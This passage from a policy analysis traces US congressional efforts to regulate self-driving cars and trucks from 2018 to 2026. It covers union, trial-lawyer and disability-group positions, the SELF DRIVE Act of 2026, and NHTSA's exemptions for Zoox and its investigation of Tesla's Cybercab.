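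Truck and bus driving mattered most to the unions because self-driving trucks and city buses would replace paid drivers, while self-driving private cars would not. The principles cite estimates that as many as 3 million transportation workers could lose their jobs or see them get much worse. These jobs are more heavily unionized than most and pay better than other work the same people could find.

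The unions also argued that drivers have duties besides driving. John Samuelsen, president of the Transport Workers Union, told a House subcommittee that bus operators help disabled passengers, report crimes and deal with emergencies (Samuelsen, 2022, *Written Statement of John Samuelsen*). He recalled a 2009 Washington Metro crash that killed nine people after the automatic controls failed to detect a stopped train and the operator of the train behind it could not stop in time.

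On trucks, the unions could point to a waiver request from two developers, Waymo and Aurora. Federal rules require the crew of a stopped truck to put out warning devices on the road, and the developers conceded that a truck with nobody aboard could not comply. They proposed warning lights on the cab instead, which the unions called less safe. The example shows that a driverless truck needs some substitute for what a driver does at the roadside, but not that every substitute would be inadequate.

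Every major bill so far had excluded heavy trucks, so labor had secured its main demand before negotiations began. Its remaining demands were harder to meet. Sponsors could not require an operator on board without giving up much of the bill's purpose, because a driverless taxi that carries an operator is of little use to a taxi company.

Labor unions could have accepted a workforce plan, but the committees drafting the bill were poorly placed to write one. Schakowsky said at the start of the February 2020 hearing that the effect on the 4.4 million people who drive for work was outside its scope. Samuelsen wanted the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee to write the workforce plan. Any deal with labor would therefore have had to involve another committee, with its own chairman and priorities.

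### The China bill and the infrastructure law

Democrats controlled both chambers in 2021, and Maria Cantwell of Washington chaired Senate Commerce. In April, Thune and Peters circulated an amendment to the Endless Frontier Act, a $100 billion research bill intended to keep the United States ahead of China. Shepardson (2021), in *Exclusive-Two U.S. senators make new push to advance self-driving cars*, reported for Reuters that the amendment would have let NHTSA exempt 15,000 vehicles per manufacturer at first and 80,000 within three years. Blumenthal had won the same limits in 2017.

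The trial lawyers objected at once, writing to senators that any bill "must include language preserving Americans' rights as they currently stand". The timing was also bad, because people had just died in a Tesla crash in Houston, allegedly with nobody in the driver's seat. On April 26 Thune postponed the committee's vote. At a hearing the next day, Blumenthal said the crash raised "many unanswered questions about technology that purports to be automated", according to Open Road Law Blog's *Proposed Amendment to Advance Self-Driving Cars Is Postponed Amidst Rising Safety Concerns* (2021). Tesla's Autopilot was only a Level 2 system, while the amendment was about vehicles that need no driver, but senators who distrusted the amendment had little reason to emphasize this difference.

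Thune filed the amendment on May 10. On the morning of the committee's vote, May 12, Greg Regan, the president of the Transportation Trades Department, wrote to senators that the amendment was "little more than a handout to the AV industry" and contained no workforce provisions (Transportation Trades Department, *Transportation Labor Opposes Anti-Worker, Anti-Safety Automated Vehicles Proposal*, 2021). Thune withdrew it that day. He hoped for a vote on the Senate floor, but on May 27 he told the Senate that bipartisan agreement had "collapsed when special interests expressed their opposition" (Office of Senator John Thune, 2021).

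Thune tried again on June 16, when the same committee considered a $78 billion surface transportation bill. The committee rejected his proposal and approved the bill 25 to 3. Thune complained that "the Teamsters and trial lawyers" seemed to own the committee's Democrats, according to Shepardson's *US push for self-driving vehicles faces union and lawyers opposition* (2021). Cantwell cited the Tesla crashes. She thought Congress could finish a self-driving bill by the end of the year, but called the remaining issues "very thorny as it relates to legal structure".

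That vote ended the sponsors' best opportunity. The committee's bill became part of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which President Biden signed in November 2021. The act renewed highway programs for five years, and Congress does not leave those unfunded for long. It also dealt with vehicle safety, so a national framework for self-driving cars would have fitted easily. According to the Center for Automotive Research's *A Brief Overview of the Light Vehicle Safety Provisions*, the act even required NHTSA to amend its standards so that cars shut off after idling too long.

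Instead the law contained small items, which the Reason Foundation's *The Senate's infrastructure bill largely ignores automated vehicles* listed: a research center, an update to the federal manual on road signs and markings, $5 million a year for a research program that could study how automated vehicles affect pavement, and a $100 million-a-year grant program that could fund automated vehicles, among other things.

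The managers of the larger bill did not need the votes of Thune's supporters. The bill had passed committee with only three votes against it, and the Senate passed the whole package 69 to 30. Accepting his amendment would have drawn unions and trial lawyers into a fight that the managers could avoid by leaving it out. A House committee had also approved a provision, backed by labor, requiring transit agencies to plan worker training for new technology, including automated vehicles, but Samuelsen testified that the final law applied the requirement only to electric buses.

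Thune and the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, blamed unions and trial lawyers for the 2021 failure, and the evidence for this is stronger than for the same charge about 2018. Unions and trial lawyers both announced their opposition, and the committee's Democrats then declined to support a bill that one of them had helped write. But the committee's stated reasons were safety and liability, and the sponsors had not settled the old dispute over liability.

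### Disability groups

The National Federation of the Blind endorsed Thune's amendment on May 11, the day before he withdrew it. States do not license blind people to drive, so a self-driving car would give them a freedom that an ordinary car cannot. Wheelchair users may be able to drive, but many cannot afford an adapted vehicle. The CCD Transportation Task Force's *Transportation Task Force Autonomous Vehicle Legislative Priorities* (2019), from a coalition of national disability organizations, put the number of disabled Americans who reported not leaving their homes in 2017 at 3.6 million.

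The two groups needed different things from Congress. In his *Letter to Chair Cantwell and Ranking Member Wicker* (2021), Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, praised two clauses. One created an exemption category for vehicles that give disabled people, including blind people, access to transportation. The other barred states from discriminating by disability when licensing people to use highly automated vehicles. Without the second clause, a state could require a passenger in a driverless car to hold a license, and so to pass a vision test.

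A wheelchair user needs a vehicle built with a ramp or lift and a way to secure the chair. The Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund (DREDF) asked for these features in 2019, along with conditions on exemptions, and the CCD Transportation Task Force (2019) opposed exemptions for inaccessible transit vehicles. Terms like these would cost manufacturers money, whereas the clause in Thune's amendment only rewarded companies that chose to provide access.

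No national disability organization appears to have opposed any of these bills outright. Several had backed the 2017 Senate bill, and the American Association of People with Disabilities had urged the committee to move it promptly. Other groups gave conditional support and added conditions over time. The CCD Transportation Task Force (2025), commenting on the 2023 House drafts, also asked for limits on preemption and a right to sue under civil rights law, which brought it closer to the positions of the states and the trial lawyers.

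Their support did not advance the bill because access for disabled people was not in dispute. The 2019 draft and the 2021 amendment both included an exemption for accessible vehicles. A senator could agree with everything Riccobono wrote and still object to the arbitration terms. The unions made their own appeal on behalf of disabled passengers, many of whom rely on paratransit, a door-to-door service whose drivers help them in and out.

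In January 2024 supporters tried putting disability access in a separate, short bill. It would have barred states from using licensing rules to keep disabled people from riding in fully driverless cars, and ordered a study of accessible infrastructure. The federation, the Blinded Veterans Association and Waymo supported it, according to Representative Stanton's office (2024). It did not become law, so removing the disputed subjects was not enough.

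### Two drafts in 2023

On July 26, 2023, after Republicans had regained the House, an Energy and Commerce subcommittee took up self-driving cars again. It considered two drafts, one from Latta and one from Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had worked with him on the 2017 bill. Latta's draft would have raised the exemption limit to 100,000 vehicles within four years, and Dingell's to 80,000 over eight, according to Insurance Journal's *Congress Wades Into Self-Driving Debate With New House Bills* (2023). The highest limits in the 2017 House and Senate bills had also been 100,000 and 80,000, respectively.

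The larger differences were that Dingell's draft required more safety data and treated the manufacturer as the driver under traffic laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Self-Driving Car Rules Get Renewed Push as Congress Eyes China*. Police would then have known whom to ticket. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, complained that Latta's draft did nothing about binding arbitration.

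Eno Center for Transportation's *House Subcommittee Looks at Reviving AV Legislation* (2023) reports that the draft legislation, presumably Dingell's, included a ban on arbitration clauses and that the witnesses spoke favorably of it. Two of the four witnesses led industry associations. If Eno's account is right, part of the industry was willing to concede the issue that had divided the two sides since 2018.

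Preemption was still disputed. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said a weaker federal rule might cancel New York City's requirement that companies follow an industry standard for safe road testing. Schakowsky, now the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called Dingell's draft a step forward but listed safety, the jobs of four million drivers and access to the courts as unresolved.

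Labor's position had shifted a little. The president of the Transport Workers Union praised Dingell's draft, according to Jalopnik's *Feds Thinking About Maybe Regulating Autonomous Vehicle*. In the Transportation Trades Department's *Key Priorities for the Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Regan declined to choose between the parties' drafts, but wrote that a federal framework was necessary and that leaving regulation to state legislatures was "a recipe for disaster". By then unions and manufacturers both wanted a national law but disagreed about what it should contain.

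Dingell warned at the hearing that a partisan bill would be as dangerous as none. Afterwards she called the day "positive and productive", but she and Latta did not produce a joint bill. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's driverless permits. *States and cities confront self-driving cars as Congress idles* (Lee, 2024) reports that by March 2024 the House committee had held seven hearings on self-driving vehicles since 2016, and that the parties were still far apart.

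## The 2026 bills for cars and trucks

Latta and Dingell finally agreed on a text in January 2026, but the agreement lasted less than a month. On February 10, a House subcommittee approved their bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, by one vote, and Dingell voted no.

In May two House committees approved much larger transportation bills almost unanimously. One contained the first national framework for self-driving trucks, which every major bill since 2017 had left out at labor's request. The other, from the committee responsible for cars, contained almost nothing about self-driving vehicles.

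### What the car bill would do

H.R. 7390 relies on a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe. Developers of self-driving vehicles commonly write these already, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Manufacturers could not sell a self-driving vehicle without one, according to the bill text in *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) on Bill Sponsor, a legislation-tracking site. The safety case would describe the hardware and software, the conditions the system can handle, and the company's safety analysis, including its criteria for judging the results. It would also explain how the vehicle does things such as detecting pedestrians, responding to school buses and emergency vehicles, obeying traffic laws and coming to a safe stop when something fails.

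The Department of Transportation would have until September 30, 2027, to issue a federal safety standard for automated driving. If it missed the deadline, it would have to explain why in a report to the committees. Senators had asked for such a standard since 2018, but this one would only require each company to complete a safety case for every version of its system and hand it over on request. It would set no minimum for how well the software drives. The department could define the required abilities more precisely, and within four years it would have to tell Congress which further standards it thought necessary.

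Sidley expects trouble even with this modest standard. The 1966 Act requires safety standards to be "stated in objective terms", and most existing standards set specific, measurable requirements. The bill describes the abilities it lists with words like "appropriately" and "sufficiently". If NHTSA found a company's safety case inadequate, the company could argue that the agency was enforcing an opinion.

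The 2017 bills would have raised the limit of 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. The 2026 bill would keep that limit but make most exemptions for missing controls unnecessary. If passengers can order the vehicle to stop safely and can then get out, no federal standard could require a steering wheel, pedals or other equipment that only a human driver needs. A vehicle that carries only goods would not need the stop command. The department could also let companies carry paying passengers, on a limited scale, in noncomplying vehicles they were still testing.

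A separate bill from Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed a higher limit. Michael Brooks (2026), who runs the Center for Auto Safety, told the subcommittee in January that the draft bill would raise the limit to 90,000 vehicles and let an exemption last five years. If NHTSA had not decided on an application within a year, the company would get its exemption automatically, even if it had not shown that its vehicles were as safe as ordinary ones.

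Once a manufacturer had developed a safety case, no state could prohibit it "in whole or in part" from selling its vehicles or introducing them into interstate commerce. States also could not require their own crash reports. They would lose this authority before federal rules on driving performance existed, which was also the main complaint in 2018. The wording is narrower than that of the 2017 bills, which would have barred state rules on the vehicles' design, construction or performance. Sidley thinks the new clause would override much existing state regulation but might let states keep control over vehicles already in use, for example by revoking a license to operate. Courts would have to decide whether a state permit requirement is a partial prohibition.

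In his January testimony, Brooks listed ten kinds of state and local authority that he thought the draft would infringe. The bill that Latta introduced on February 5 protects eight of them by name, including traffic law, insurance, vehicle registration and environmental rules, but omits licensing and crash investigation. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee, then drafted a longer list, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026). It would have protected state authority over the operation of vehicles if that authority was "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the driving system. Under that wording, it would again be hard to separate rules about operating a vehicle from rules about how its software performs. No amendment appears in the record of the vote, so the subcommittee may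 not have adopted Bilirakis's version.

The bill preserves common-law liability but does not mention forced arbitration. In 2018, an offer on arbitration briefly won the trial lawyers' support before they rejected it, and this bill offers them less on that issue.

### The 12 to 11 vote

Business groups wanted the bill mainly for its national rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) that the bill would prevent a patchwork of state regulation and make the Department of Transportation finish overdue work on the technology. The carmakers' association told the subcommittee that other countries were racing to dominate the field. Bilirakis emphasized safety, calling self-driving vehicles a way to save lives "by reducing human error", according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).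 Human error is a good reason to want competent automated drivers, but whether the bill would keep incompetent ones off the road depends on the safety case.

Brooks thought it would not. He compared the safety case to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". This is a little unfair, since NHTSA could demand the document, and the bill would let the agency seek civil penalties from a company that didn't have one. But the bill does not require a company to submit its safety case before putting vehicles on the road, and it sets no minimum standard for it.

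Democrats also wanted more data, and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts asked for information on unexpected stops and their effect on emergency crews. During a recent blackout in San Francisco, some Waymo cars had stopped and blocked traffic when the signals went dark. The bill would create a national database to replace NHTSA's crash-reporting order for self-driving vehicles. Companies would have to report only crashes that met certain conditions, such as a death, an airbag deployment or a towed vehicle, so they would not have to report a car that blocked a fire engine without crashing.

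On February 10, the subcommittee advanced eleven of twelve bills by voice vote, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. It advanced the other, the SELF DRIVE Act, by 12 to 11 along party lines. The Energy and Commerce Committee's calendar lists a subcommittee meeting, and the legislative history in FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) records that the subcommittee forwarded the bill to the full committee, with no later action. Smart Cities Dive (2026) and Fox News's *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026) instead reported a vote of the full committee.

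Dingell had stepped back from the bill before the vote. In January Latta's office called it bipartisan and said he and Dingell had drafted it together, but when he introduced it on February 5, he was its only sponsor. All eleven cosponsors that FastDemocracy lists are Republicans. Smart Cities Dive reported that Dingell had withdrawn her sponsorship and that opponents voted against the bill because of worries about preemption and weak data reporting.

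Her own explanation was less specific. At the January hearing she said, "we've still got stakeholders that are concerned." *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (Dingell, 2026), written for the February meeting, did not discuss the bill or her decision. In it she warned that without "strong oversight" bad actors and foreign competitors would exploit gaps in regulation. The concerned stakeholders probably included unions, since Bloomberg Government reported that they had resisted the bill while an industry group representing Waymo pushed for it. The National Governors Association had also objected to the bill's effect on state authority. Dingell had warned against a partisan bill in 2023, and by February adding her name to this one would not have made it bipartisan.

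Nobody on the committee treated the vote as final. Dingell said she still expected a bipartisan law. Pallone, the senior Democrat on the full committee, said it would take time to get the bill right. Guthrie agreed, but pointed out that the committee was trying to meet a deadline, because the law that funds highway programs would expire on September 30.

### An auto safety bill without self-driving cars

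The House Energy and Commerce Committee writes the vehicle safety part of the highway package, and Guthrie's bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389), was meant to be that part. In February the bill still included what a committee staff memo, *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026), called "significant reforms" to the exemption process. On May 21 the full committee approved an amended version 48 to 1, according to its *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026).

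By then the members had put aside the dispute over self-driving cars. The text drafted for the May meeting, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), has no section on safety cases, exemptions or state regulation of automated driving. Its provisions on automation are mostly meant to inform buyers. One section creates a working group on teaching the public how partially automated cars differ from self-driving ones, another requires consumer information about partially automated cars, and a third incorporates a bill that had aimed to stop manufacturers from suggesting that driver-assistance features can drive the car.

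The members agreed on many other provisions. The text renews NHTSA's vehicle safety programs for five years and includes repair rights, AM radio in every vehicle and permanent daylight saving time. It also bans vehicles from manufacturers that foreign adversaries control, an issue the United Auto Workers wrote to the committee about.

Some of these provisions took real bargaining. A group named for Magnus White, a 17-year-old cyclist killed by a driver, had campaigned for automatic emergency brakes that detect cyclists. In a letter printed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2026), the group thanked the committee for a "thoughtful compromise" that gave the Department of Transportation three years to issue the rule and manufacturers three more to comply. So the committee could settle a safety dispute between industry and advocates when both sides cared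 mainly about dates and technical requirements. The car bill also had to decide who would regulate and who could sue.

### Trucks in the highway bill

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee writes the largest part of the highway package. In May its chairman, Sam Graves of Missouri, and its senior Democrat, Rick Larsen of Washington, introduced the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), which would authorize $580 billion over five years, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026). The committee approved it 62 to 2 on May 22.

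The bill has a subtitle on self-driving commercial vehicles. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, summarizes it, although despite the title, only the committee had passed it. Like the car bill, the subtitle requires a safety case, but the terms differ.

| | Car bill (H.R. 7390) | Truck framework (H.R. 8870) |
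|---|---|---|
| What the safety case must show | No unreasonable risk, in the manufacturer's judgment | Performance at least as safe as a human-driven vehicle |
| Deadline for the federal standard | September 30, 2027 | Two years |
| Crash reports | A new database replaces NHTSA's order for self-driving vehicles | The reporting that NHTSA's order requires becomes permanent |
| State law | New limits on state authority | Existing federal limits on state truck safety laws also cover self-driving trucks |
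| Human on board | No requirement at Level 4 or 5 | Required for hazardous cargo that needs warning placards, for vehicles carrying mainly children, and at Level 3 |
| Workers | No program | Grants for jobs and training |

The framework would also require people who supervise these trucks remotely to be in the United States and hold the proper license. Their hours monitoring a truck would count toward the legal limit on driving time. A committee with seats for labor, industry, police and safety groups would recommend further rules, including a limit on how many trucks one person could oversee. The department could require extra training for the remote staff of buses and some other services.

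These terms overlap with the transportation unions' 2021 principles, but the framework would let a Level 4 truck with ordinary freight cross the country with nobody aboard, which the unions most wanted to prevent. The bill also permits the cab-mounted warning lights that the unions had called less safe.

Vince Fong, a California Republican who had written an earlier trucking bill, describes the framework differently from Holland & Knight. *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026), from his office, lists a ban on regulations that "uniquely burden" self-driving trucks. That ban seems to conflict with requiring a human on some self-driving vehicles while not requiring a second human on ordinary ones. Fong's list seems to describe his original bill. Two of the industry groups he quotes say that the highway bill includes "key provisions" of that bill, which implies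 that the committee left some out.

Fong argued that conflicting state rules were holding back a technology that 35 states already allowed in some form. He also cited a shortage of 80,000 truck drivers in 2021 that forecasters expected to double by 2030. If the shortage is that large, the first driverless trucks would mostly fill jobs that nobody is available to do, which weakens the unions' argument about lost jobs. But the grants for drivers suggest that the committee did not want to rely on the shortage to answer the unions. Aurora and Kodiak, which develop self-driving trucks, praised the framework in Fong's release, but no union appears there. The industry's support doesn't show that labor had agreed to the terms, only that labor's likely objections didn't lose the bill many votes.

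### Why trucks did better than cars

The 62 to 2 vote was on a bill that paid for roads, bridges and transit, so it is weak evidence of how many members like driverless trucks. To vote against the trucks, a member would have had to vote against $580 billion for projects in every state. The SELF DRIVE Act was a separate bill without that funding, so a Democrat who disliked its preemption clause could vote no without rejecting money for those projects.

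The highway package alone does not explain why cars and trucks fared differently. The Energy and Commerce Committee was also writing part of this must-pass package and could have included the SELF DRIVE Act. It left the bill out, and its part of the package won 48 votes. Other differences between cars and trucks probably mattered too.

One difference was that Transportation and Infrastructure oversees how trucks and buses operate, including who drives them and for how long, while Energy and Commerce oversees how vehicles are built. The committees that drafted the earlier car bills were therefore poorly placed to write the workforce plan that unions wanted. In 2026, Transportation and Infrastructure could put job grants, licensing rules for remote staff and a framework for the trucks in one bill, and bargain over them together.

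States also had less to lose on trucks. Federal law already limited state rules on the safety of commercial trucks, and a federal agency set requirements for inspections and drivers' hours. Peters and colleagues describe the preemption provision as a clarification that the existing law covers self-driving trucks. States that require a human driver in every truck could still lose those laws, and disputes over driverless trucks have reached the courts, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026). For cars, Congress would take away powers over driving that states have always had.

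The chairman and the senior Democrat on the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee introduced the highway bill together, so they had to agree on the truck provisions before anyone voted. Latta and Dingell had tried to work the same way, but neither led their committee, and their agreement did not bind Guthrie or Pallone. When Dingell left, no Democrat remained to defend the bill.

### The highway bill runs out of time

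In June, the House leadership was expected to bring the highway bill and Guthrie's auto safety bill to the floor together that month or in July. Peters and colleagues wrote that Energy and Commerce leaders still hoped to add the SELF DRIVE Act to the final package, and that the Senate Commerce Committee was reportedly working on legislation for both cars and trucks. On July 16, Ogozalek (2026) reported in E&E News that Graves did not expect a House vote until after the August recess, which would leave a few weeks before the September 30 deadline.

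The House missed the deadline. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, written for the advocacy group Transportation for America, Davis (2026) reports that by November 6 the House had neither debated nor voted on the bill, and that fewer than 20 working days remained in the session. The Sierra Club's *Demand Congress Pass A Smarter Infrastructure Bill*, an undated appeal from after the election, says that Congress is considering "another extension" of the 2021 highway law, which suggests that lawmakers have already extended it at least once. A highway bill is must-pass only in the sense that the funding has to continue, and Congress can extend the funding for months at a time without passing anything new, including rules for self-driving trucks.

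Critics of the larger bill had other reasons for opposing it. Freemark (2026), in *Congress's Transportation Reauthorization Bill Would Drastically Underfund Transit and Rail Projects*, published by the Urban Institute, a Washington research group, argued that the bill would make Americans more dependent on cars. Davis called it another bipartisan compromise in which Congress kept money moving without asking what the money achieved. The truck framework therefore depends on how Congress settles a dispute about transit, rail and road spending.

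The bill expires with the current Congress at the start of January 2027, when Democrats take over the House. Larsen, who will then chair the Transportation Committee, wants to base a new highway bill on the BUILD America 250 Act. That improves the truck framework's chances, since he helped introduce the bill that contains it. Davis would rather start over, and notes that as many as a third of the committee's seats may change hands.

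The prospects for the car bill are harder to judge. Latta will be in the minority, and the natural choice to chair Energy and Commerce is Pallone, a longtime opponent of forced arbitration. In February, Pallone said he also wants a bipartisan auto safety title in the highway law (Pallone 2026, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). A Democratic version would probably require more data and protect more lawsuits, and at least some of the industry seemed willing to accept that in 2023. Congress would still have to decide what states may do about driverless cars until NHTSA has a standard for how well they must drive.

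## Exemptions and new federal standards made without Congress

On July 30, 2026, while the highway bill awaited a House vote, NHTSA cleared a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals to carry paying passengers. The agency did not need a new law, because the 1966 Act lets it exempt a limited number of vehicles from its safety standards and also rewrite the standards. Five weeks later, Tesla put a similar car into service without asking for an exemption.

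### How an exemption works

A company that wants to sell a vehicle that does not meet a standard can apply to NHTSA under section 30113 of Title 49. People usually call the result a Part 555 exemption, after the regulation that sets out the procedure. NHTSA must find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the Act. It must also find one of the four grounds in the U.S. Code's *General exemptions*:

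- meeting the standard would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply;
- the exemption would help the company develop or field-test a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard;
- the exemption would help it develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering safety;
- the standard would stop the company from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one that complies.

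Hardship exemptions can last up to three years, but only manufacturers that built no more than 10,000 vehicles in their latest year of production qualify. Exemptions on the other grounds can last up to two years and cover at most 2,500 vehicles sold in the United States in any 12-month period. To renew an exemption, a company must apply again and meet the same tests. NHTSA takes public comments on each application, publishes its reasons when it grants one, and can attach whatever terms it considers appropriate.

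A two-year exemption covers at most 5,000 vehicles, or 10,000 over four years if renewed once. The 2017 bills would have allowed far more.

| Vehicles one manufacturer could exempt | First two years | Four years |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | 5,000 | 10,000, with a renewal |
| 2017 House bill | 75,000 | 275,000 |
| 2017 Senate bill after committee | 55,000 | 215,000 |

In 2026, Guthrie's draft would have raised the limit to 90,000, while Latta's bill would have kept it at 2,500 and removed most of the reasons to need an exemption.

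The present cap is close to the size of a large robotaxi fleet. Waymo, the Alphabet company that dominates the American market, had recalled 3,900 vehicles by June 2026, according to Hawkins's *After 3,900 Waymo Recalls, The US Suggests Removing Brake Requirements For Robotaxis* (2026). A recall can miss part of a fleet, so this number is only a rough guide to fleet size. A fleet of 3,900 would exceed one year's allowance but fit within two years' allowance.

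Waymo has not needed the allowance because it fits its driving system to cars that keep their steering wheels, pedals and mirrors. Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* contrasts Waymo with Zoox, whose vehicles require a federal approval that Waymo's current fleet does not. Nobody uses the controls in Waymo's cars, but they add cost and take up space.

### Nuro and General Motors

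Nuro, a California startup, got the first exemption for a self-driving vehicle in February 2020, more than a year after it applied. Its R2 was a small, low-speed delivery vehicle with no room for people. NHTSA excused it from requirements for mirrors, a conventional windshield and the way a backup camera switches off, none of which protects anyone when the vehicle carries only goods. The exemption allowed up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. Nuro deployed far fewer, and later began licensing its driving software to other companies.

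General Motors applied in January 2018 for an exemption for a version of the Chevrolet Bolt without a steering wheel, which it hoped to put into service in 2019. NHTSA did not ask for public comments until March 2019, and GM withdrew the petition in 2020. In February 2022 GM and Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary, applied for another exemption for the Origin, a purpose-built shuttle. NHTSA had not decided on that petition by October 2023, when a Cruise car dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco. GM stopped work on the Origin in July 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty among its reasons, and gave up on robotaxis that December without having put either of the vehicles in its petitions into service.

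Delay did more damage to these projects than the 2,500 cap, which stopped none of them despite taking up so much of the debate in Congress. When Zoox's petition came up for comment in March 2026, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the agency had spent years reviewing several other petitions. The 2019 staff draft would have set a deadline for these decisions. A faster process might not have saved the Origin, though, because Cruise had lost its California permits by then for reasons unrelated to the vehicle's lack of pedals.

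### Zoox's route to an exemption

Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a robotaxi with seats that face each other and no place for a driver. At first, Zoox certified that the vehicle met every federal standard instead of asking for an exemption. NHTSA began investigating that certification in 2023.

A separate provision, section 30114(a), gave both sides an alternative. It lets NHTSA exempt vehicles for research, demonstrations and similar purposes, with no limit on numbers. NHTSA had historically used this power only for imported vehicles, and American-built vehicles had no equivalent program. Between 2016 and 2024, it exempted 347 imported self-driving vehicles for 295 projects in 31 states, according to its letter to Zoox (NHTSA, 2025).

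The Biden administration had planned to change that through AV STEP, a voluntary program that NHTSA proposed on January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump took office. Companies that joined would have accepted independent safety assessments and extra reporting. In return, they could have received federal permission to operate, including with vehicles that did not meet the standards. The new administration kept the plan to make American vehicles eligible and acted on it faster. On April 24, 2025, the Department of Transportation announced a framework for self-driving vehicles that also loosened crash reporting, and NHTSA's chief counsel wrote that the agency would consider American vehicles case by case. NHTSA later cited the AV STEP proposal in support of its reading of the statute. It has not put the program into effect, and left it out of a July 2026 summary of its work on self-driving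 vehicles.

On August 4, 2025, NHTSA gave Zoox a one-year demonstration exemption with 28 conditions. Zoox could not keep any fares. It could run no more than 50 vehicles at a time until it had reported on a full month of operation and met with the agency. NHTSA specified which roads Zoox could use and limited speeds to 25 miles per hour in San Francisco and 45 in the county that includes Las Vegas. The vehicles had to stay off the road in heavy rain and whenever no trained remote assistant was on duty. Zoox had to report crashes within one business day, and had five business days to report any vehicle stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes. In 2026, Lori Trahan asked for data on unexpected stops, which NHTSA already required of Zoox.

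The exemption also settled the dispute over certification. Zoox had to remove or cover its statements that the vehicles met federal standards, and NHTSA closed its investigation, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal.

Zoox applied for a commercial exemption on August 22, 2025, arguing that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that complied. The request covered parts of eight standards, on defrosters, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, window glass and crash protection. NHTSA asked the company for more information, then published the petition in the Federal Register (2026) in March and gave the public 30 days to comment. It approved the petition 11 months after Zoox filed it. The exemption runs from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028, and Zoox announced that it would start charging for rides in Las Vegas on August 10.

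Zoox had 105 vehicles at the time, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), so it will take a while to reach 5,000. NHTSA also issued an interim rule that day allowing exemptions for vehicles built before the exemption took effect, which companies with demonstration fleets needed to start charging passengers.

NHTSA wrote in its decision that it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption, because no federal standard covers how well an automated system drives. It could compare Zoox's stopping distance with that of a car with a brake pedal, but it had no federal test of judgment in traffic. Cathy Chase of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety told Axios that she saw "a finger on the scale" for mass deployment without evidence that the vehicles were safe.

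NHTSA used the terms of the exemption to oversee how Zoox's vehicles drive. Under what it called enhanced oversight, Zoox operates within authorizations that the agency can update and expand as the technology matures (NHTSA, 2026). This gives NHTSA more control over Zoox's 105 vehicles than over Waymo's thousands, which never needed its permission. The amount of supervision therefore depends on whether a car has pedals, which is an odd result if the aim is to supervise software.

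### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in the Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. The two-seat car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the car as meeting every applicable standard and planned to expand to more vehicles and places. The agency opened an investigation the same day. NHTSA's one-page opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), estimates that there are 1,000 of the cars. It identifies the central issue as how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply to them.

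The missing brake pedal is a bigger problem than the missing steering wheel. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that federal standards do not require a steering wheel, although some refer to one indirectly. But under standard 135, "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", and NHTSA has told Tesla that no manufacturer can certify compliance with that provision without a foot control.

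CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) describes 21 requests for information that the agency sent Tesla on September 10. NHTSA asked whether a person could drive the car with temporary controls attached, and whether Tesla had relied on such controls to certify it. If it had, Tesla would have to explain how it could then remove them, because federal law prohibits making required safety equipment inoperative. The requests do not establish that Tesla used temporary controls. NHTSA also demanded any evidence that the cars did not comply, including tests that Tesla considered invalid, and an explanation of how they could comply without an exemption.

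Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply and got until October 30. Rivers (2026) reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version of Tesla's reply is a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential, so outsiders cannot judge its legal argument.

Before the launch, Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise and Aurora, told Axios that the Zoox decision would help Tesla self-certify the Cybercab, because NHTSA had stated that the performance of the driving software was not central to meeting the standards. That removes one possible objection to the Cybercab, whose camera-only system has been heavily criticized, but the car's lack of a foot brake remains an objection. NHTSA would have had no reason to exempt Zoox from the brake standard if the standard did not apply to a car with no driver.

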